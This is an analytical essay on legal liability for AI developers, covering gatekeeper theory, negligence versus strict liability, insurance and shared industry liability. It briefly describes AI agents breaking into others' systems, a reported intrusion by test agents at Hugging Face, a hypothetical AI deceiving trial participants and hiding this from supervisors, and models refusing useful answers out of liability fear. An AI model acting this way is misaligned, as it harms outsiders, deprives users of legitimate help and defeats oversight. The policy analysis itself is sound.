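Suppose a developer could stop its agents from breaking into gyms' booking systems, but only by spending money. If the gyms bear the losses, the developer has little financial reason to spend it. Making the developer liable for those losses would give it a stronger reason. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how strong this incentive is under different liability rules, but there is much less evidence on how companies respond in practice.

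### When a contributor should pay

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should also penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but could prevent the misconduct, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He thinks the case for penalising these gatekeepers is good if ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene, wrongdoers cannot avoid the gatekeeper by going elsewhere, and the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. When a shop reports a refund fraud, most of these conditions hold for the developer of a hosted agent. The third is the weakest, because the fraudster can run an open model on his own computer instead.

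In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Landes and Lichtman (2003) considered the same problem for photocopiers, personal computers and Napster. Suing everybody who copies a song is expensive, so it can be cheaper to hold the maker of the tool liable. But the maker may respond by making the tool worse for lawful users.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A platform serves safe firms and harmful ones, and each pays a price p for every interaction with the platform's users. A harmful firm causes harm with probability θ, and a court makes the platform pay w each time that happens. By blocking a harmful firm, the platform therefore gains

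θw − p,

which is the damages it avoids minus the price it no longer collects. If the platform is immune, w is zero and blocking the firm only loses it money.

With agents, the harmful firm could be a fraudster who pays $200 a year for an agent and uses it to cause shops $1,000 in expected losses. If he can pay for those losses and the shops can find him, the threat of a lawsuit deters him and the developer's liability adds nothing. If he can't pay, a developer that is immune loses $200 by closing his account, while a developer that has to cover the losses gains $800, because it avoids $1,000 in losses and gives up $200 in fees. Raising the subscription price would not work as well, because it drives out wrongdoers only if they value the agent less than honest customers do, and the fraudster values it highly.

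Hua and Spier also found that a platform's liability can be too high. Suppose the fraudster gains $600 from his $1,000 of harm. Blocking him then benefits society by only $400, but a fully liable developer would spend up to $800 to find him. This reasoning suits a careless advertiser, whose business has some value, but it is odd to count a thief's takings as a benefit to society. If those takings are left out, the developer's incentive is no longer excessive.

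The model supports less liability where users choose each transaction and can see how carefully the platform checks its sellers, because users will pay less on a careless platform. Someone buying an agent can likewise choose a safe one if she can tell which agents are safe. The gym cannot choose whose agents visit its website, so the economic case for liability is strongest when the people harmed are outsiders like the gym.

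Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that older economic defences of platform immunity failed to consider that platforms can make money from bad actors and can now monitor automatically. On their account, economics no longer justifies broad immunity once the analysis includes both facts. The point about monitoring applies even more strongly to a hosted agent, since every step it takes already passes through the developer's servers.

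### One safeguard under four rules

Suppose each customer's agent has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $100,000 of harm to somebody else. A safeguard would reduce the chance to 0.4 percent and cost $400 per customer per year. It would prevent $600 of expected harm per customer per year (0.6 percent of $100,000), so it is worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much each incident costs the developer. The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost per customer.

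| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for intent | $0 | $400 | Leave it out |
| Injunction, with $5,000 of legal fees per incident | $50 | $420 | Leave it out |
| Negligence | $1,000 | $400 | Install it |
| Strict liability | $1,000 | $800 | Install it |

Under an intent rule like the one in *Cox*, a developer that does not want the harm pays nothing for it. The developer might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, but the law adds no financial reason to do so.

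Under the injunction regime, the safeguard saves the developer only $30 in legal fees until a court has ordered the developer to prevent further incidents. After that, if the court fines only culpable breaches, as German courts do, and installing the safeguard counts as reasonable care, the developer will install it when the fine exceeds $40,000 per incident. The German ceiling of 250,000 euros is well above that, but a Munich court imposed only 1,500 euros over an online article. Getting an order can also take years. Rolex waited more than seven years between its first judgment and its final injunction, and a developer with a million customers would have 6,000 avoidable incidents a year without the safeguard.

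Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to install this safeguard than strict liability does. Under the Hand formula, leaving it out is negligent because it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer that installs it owes nothing for the incidents that still happen, so it saves $600 per customer, compared with $200 under strict liability. Suppose, however, that only half the victims find out whose agent harmed them, and the rest never sue. Without the safeguard, the developer then expects to pay $500 under either rule. With it, the developer expects to pay $400 under negligence and $600 under strict liability, so it installs the safeguard only under negligence. Strict liability for agents may therefore achieve little unless victims can identify the developer.

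Strict liability gives developers more reason than negligence does to invent safeguards that no court yet expects. Suppose the developer could invent a second safeguard, costing $200, that reduces the remaining risk from 0.4 to 0.1 percent, preventing another $300 of harm. Under strict liability, the developer gains $100 by inventing it. Under negligence, the developer already owes nothing, so it gains nothing until courts or competitors treat the new safeguard as normal. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

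The two rules also affect how much people use agents. Under negligence, victims bear the remaining $400 of expected harm per customer, so the price of the agent doesn't include it. A customer who values the agent at $600 above its ordinary running costs will pay $400 for the safeguard, although her use costs society $800. Strict liability would add the remaining $400 to the price, and she would stop using the agent. That is the right result unless her use also benefits other people. If they gain $300 from it, society loses $100 when she stops.

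The table assumes that victims can prove causation, which is harder under negligence. A victim normally has to show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her particular harm. Here the safeguard would have prevented 60 percent of incidents, so every victim can meet this standard. If it would have prevented only 40 percent, no victim could, and the developer would pay nothing however cheap the safeguard was. Weil has emphasized this problem. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan acknowledges it in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* but points out that American courts often relax the requirement. In a 1998 case, for instance, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

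### Harms larger than the company

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do take too little care and engage in risky activities too often, because they cannot lose more than they have. The same limit applies to companies. When a fraudster cannot pay damages, that is a reason to make the developer liable, but if the harm is large enough, the developer cannot pay in full either.

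Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table show what each choice would cost the developer under strict liability and what it would cost everyone together.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
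|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable company chooses the basic one, because it can never pay more than $5 billion.

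Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful company can escape liability altogether and so avoid bankruptcy. His own numbers only partly support this. If a court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company will choose it, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if the court insists on the comprehensive regime, which easily passes the Hand test, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it will go back to the basic regime. A real company can't be sure what a jury will demand, so each extra precaution might still improve its chances of avoiding liability. He concedes that the incentive depends on how closely the court's standard follows the reduction in risk.

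He also warns that after a first disaster, a developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit in a few years has little left to lose, and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, so Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug, deceives people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. If the jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Weil would let the participants recover that amount as punitive damages, which adds $20 million to each person's award.

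American courts would resist such an award because they usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss, which here would be 200 times. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and thinks that state courts or legislatures could remove them. The developer also bears the full $2 billion only if such a lawsuit is certain. If only one in ten such systems first causes a small accident that reveals the danger, the award would have to be $20 billion, which might itself exceed what the company can pay. Weil concedes that his approach works badly if such warnings are rare. It also requires someone willing to sue. The intrusion at Hugging Face looks like a near miss, but Hugging Face has not joined any of the three lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct.

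### What happened when contributors became liable

Bars offer some of the best evidence on whether liability changes how contributors behave. In many American states, a bar that serves an obviously drunk customer can owe damages to the people he then injures on the road. The driver is the primary wrongdoer and often can't pay. Rammohan and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of these laws in 2011. Among the studies that measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes, the median reduction where bars were liable was 6.4 percent, with a range from 3.7 to 11.3 percent.

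States that hold bars liable may also be tougher on drunk driving in other ways, so comparisons between states can exaggerate the effect of liability. Wagenaar and Holder (1991) instead studied how crashes in Texas changed after two major lawsuits against bars. Single-vehicle night-time crashes with injuries fell by 6.5 percent after the first lawsuit was filed in 1983, and by a further 5.3 percent after the second was filed in 1984. Bar owners seem to have reacted to news of the lawsuits before the law on their liability was settled. But there was also a national campaign against drunk driving in the early 1980s, so it is hard to attribute the whole fall to the lawsuits.

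The comparison with agents is fairly close when the developer can see warning signs. A barman can hear a customer slurring his words, and a developer can see that a user has used twelve accounts to ask for pictures of broken headphones. The comparison is weaker when the request is innocent and the agent itself goes wrong, because the user gives no warning signs.

Liability for others' wrongs can also leave lawful users with fewer services, as it may have done with open Wi-Fi in Germany. In 2014, when the owner of an open network there still risked warning letters over strangers' downloads, the internet industry association eco counted about two open hotspots per 10,000 people in Germany and about 29 in Britain. Liability plausibly explains some of the gap, but eco was campaigning against the rule, and the two countries differ in other ways.

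Comparing Germany before and after the 2017 reform, which removed most of this liability, would control for some of those differences, but not for everything else that changed. The European Union began paying towns to install public Wi-Fi soon after the reform, so an increase in open networks would not by itself show that the reform had worked. Many listeners had also moved to streaming services by then, so a fall in music piracy would not show that the old liability had been unnecessary.

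Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a better test of whether duties on platforms affect harm offline. From 2018 it required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures. The economists Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz compared how hate crimes against refugees changed in towns with more and less far-right social media use. Where such use was one standard deviation higher, the law reduced these crimes by about 1 percent. They also found that posts became less hateful.

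One percent is a small effect, but it is a reduction in actual attacks, not just in reported posts. The result depends on both groups of towns otherwise following the same trend, which is a strong assumption because attacks on refugees had recently risen and fallen sharply. The law also let a regulator fine platforms but gave victims no new claim for damages, so the result is better evidence for duties on contributors in general than for civil liability.

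For AI companies, the only evidence is the order in which lawsuits and safety changes occurred. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The company announced new protections for minors around the same time, introduced a separate model for teenagers in December, and a year later said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Ramakrishnan notes a report that the company and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026. Similarly, OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who had killed himself, sued it on 26 August 2025.

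This timing makes it likely that the companies were responding to public pressure, of which the lawsuits were an important part. But newspaper coverage, questions from regulators and draft laws came at the same time, so the timing does not show how much effect the lawsuits had on their own. It also does not show that the measures prevented any deaths, or that the companies would not have introduced them a few months later anyway. A company can also react quickly to a lawsuit without fixing much, as the Guangzhou website did with its filter against Ultraman pictures.

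### Weil and Ramakrishnan on negligence

Weil starts from the fact that training and releasing powerful AI creates risks for people who have no say in it. If developers have to pay for the resulting harm, they can use their own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. A regulator would have to choose precautions in advance, knowing less than the companies do. A jury decides after a particular system has failed, and can learn about the danger from how it failed. Under strict liability, the jury also does not have to decide what careful development would have looked like.

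Weil adds, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence fails altogether when a model behaves in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because the victim has no missing precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a House of Lords judge who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others, and a Pennsylvania court that applied similar reasoning to a drug too harmful for anyone to take. In his research, AI developers defended themselves by arguing that they had taken reasonable precautions. He found none that argued that nobody could have prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

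Ramakrishnan is right that courts can treat a release as careless. But when millions of people rely on an agent, judges may find it easier to order the company to pay for the occasional break-in than to rule that it should never have released the agent, which supports Weil's position.

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence mainly because it is broad. Product liability may not cover a company's internal tests, the theft of a model or many open releases, but the duty to take reasonable care can cover them all. He admits present law leaves gaps and proposes two changes. Developers should owe a duty of care even for purely financial or emotional harm if their model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. And if a model plainly malfunctions, the jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence. One of his definitions of a malfunction is conduct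 that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. This definition comes from the idea of law-following AI, which he helped to develop.

Under these rules, Hugging Face could probably take a negligence claim to a jury by proving what the agents did. OpenAI could still try to show that it had isolated and monitored the test with reasonable care. The rules would therefore give the victim most of the practical benefit of strict liability without making the developer pay for accidents it could not reasonably have avoided.

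### Whether liability discourages looking for risks

The alert that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised on 27 June is some of the most useful evidence against the company. A cynical lawyer at another developer might conclude that having no such tool is legally safer. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive the most troubling effect of tort law on AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do. Test results can help a claimant prove that a model caused the harm, and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the danger.

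In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) take the more hopeful view that good records protect careful companies. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that a company can significantly reduce its exposure to liability by thoroughly documenting how it manages risk. That seems right for a company that finds a problem and repairs it, but is much less reassuring for one that can't repair the problem or decides that the repair would delay a release.

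Strict liability gives developers less reason to stay ignorant of their models' flaws. A developer must compensate victims whatever it knew, so finding a flaw early lets it prevent incidents it would otherwise pay for. But it still benefits from hiding evidence that its model was involved. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If criminals run the model on their own computers, no log will connect their attack to the developer, so releasing the weights may protect it better from lawsuits even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence, a court could at least treat the release itself as careless.

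Neither rule is enough here, so the law would need separate incentives for developers to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that harmed somebody and either failed to discover or disclose the incident or employed no independent investigators. He ultimately thinks that liability cannot ensure such investigation and that outside experts or officials need the power to check developers' work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) already preferred regulation to tort law if forced to choose, but expected lawsuits to fill the gap until regulation arrived.

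### Refusals and smaller companies

A developer can always reduce its liability by making its agents do less. Suppose that people ask a model about the safe dose of a common medicine, and that an accurate answer is worth $5 to the average person who asks. One answer in ten million contributes to a death that a court values at $10 million. The expected harm is $1 per answer, so answering is worthwhile. But a developer that charges a flat subscription earns almost nothing extra from the answer, and a rule that made it pay for every such death would cost it an average of $1 per answer, so it may well train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for these deaths, because giving the information was reasonable.

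Weil would deal with lost benefits by subsidising useful AI directly. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy wouldn't help in this case. The company would receive the money whether or not the model answered, and would still save $1 by refusing. A subsidy for each useful answer would solve the problem in theory, but it is hard to imagine an agency that could administer one.

Both men describe incentives, and neither gives data on how often models refuse because of liability. Some website hosts removed lawful material to protect their safe harbour, which suggests that the concern is realistic. In its published principles for its models, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic also warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Anthropic therefore knows of the pressure and is trying to resist it, partly because customers dislike a model that refuses too much.

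The concern is strongest for information, which has many good uses that the developer can't distinguish from the bad ones. It is weaker for an agent that acts on other people's property, because a user loses nothing he had a right to when the agent won't cancel a stranger's booking. Some cases will still be difficult, such as an agent that refuses to tidy a shared folder because some of the files might belong to a colleague. A strict rule limited to plain malfunctions would cause fewer needless refusals than one that also covered every criminal use of a general skill. Ramakrishnan himself is open to the narrower rule.

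Another objection is that liability favours large companies. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Some costs do weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A legal team that costs $2 million a year adds $2 per customer for a company with a million customers and $200 for one with ten thousand. Damages are different because they grow with the number of customers.

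Small companies can also use bankruptcy to avoid paying for harm, which this argument leaves out. Suppose a company has ten thousand customers and only $1 million in assets. On the figures in the earlier example, the safeguard would cost it $4 million a year, and without it the company should expect $10 million of harm. It can't pay either sum, so its best plan is to leave out the safeguard, charge less than its careful competitors and go bankrupt when the lawsuits arrive. Strict liability therefore rewards such developers for leaving out safeguards, unless something guarantees that they can pay for the harm.

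### Contracts, insurance and shared losses

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worries that lawsuits could end the rapid growth of American software, prefers contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that a business and its AI supplier know more about their risks than a court does, and can agree in advance on who pays for what. AI systems could negotiate each contract in moments. A developer might offer to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but much less for a hospital, where mistakes cost more. Customers would know what they would be paid, whereas lawsuits pay a few lucky claimants a great deal and many others nothing. In return, developers that joined the system would gain protection from tort claims. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms and would require developers to publish basic facts about their models' reliability and security.

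This arrangement is much more attractive for the customer whose agent deletes her own files than for the gym. A reader replied to Ball's essay that the hard question is what happens to an injured outsider who has no contract with anybody. Ball says that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the developer and its customer would both save money by leaving it out. Lawmakers would have to require this compensation and set the amounts, and the result would look much like compulsory liability insurance.

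Ball also considers a compromise in which companies or a standards body write down good safety practices, and developers that follow them are protected from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the standard and insure itself instead. But once a developer meets the standard, it gains nothing by doing more, which is the same problem negligence has with new safeguards. Ball himself expects that courts would gradually erode the protection, as he thinks they have eroded other limits on liability.

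Insurance could help with companies that can't pay damages. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. The company with $1 million in assets would then pay a premium of about $1,000 per customer without the safeguard and $400 with it, so it would have the same reason as a rich company to install the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check whether the safeguard is there and how well it works. A developer that couldn't find affordable insurance could not release its model unless its investors provided the money, so the requirement would also act like a licence.

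Insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. The nuclear industry faced the same problem, and in 1957 Congress capped its liability for accidents in exchange for compulsory insurance. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only when regulators already know how to make the technology safe, as he thinks they do for nuclear power. He wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they have more reason to find out how to prevent them. Ball doubts that developers would respond either way, since managers tend not to think about such extreme losses.

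In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company can't. In the example of the $200 billion disaster, the developer would lose its $5 billion and its competitors would share the other $195 billion. Each company would therefore have a reason to watch the others, share its safety tools and agree on common standards. Friedman models this on American funds through which insurers cover a failed competitor's customers. The other companies would normally pay only after the responsible one had run out of money, so that it could not take risks at their expense.

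Friedman would divide the bill among companies according to how risky each one is, which a formula could estimate from computing power, the size of a company's models and its AI revenue. All three mostly measure a company's size. A large developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe no less, and a small reckless one would owe little, so the formula would need a measure of actual precautions. Competitors would also have to let each other inspect their most valuable secrets, and they might use common standards to keep newcomers out. Friedman expects that agreements of this kind between competitors might need an exemption from competition law.

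Even a whole industry may not be able to pay for the worst case. Friedman mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For smaller losses, though, sharing the loss would give companies a financial reason to care about one another's mistakes, which neither negligence nor strict liability does. A competitor that might have to pay if another of OpenAI's agents escaped would want to know how OpenAI isolates them.
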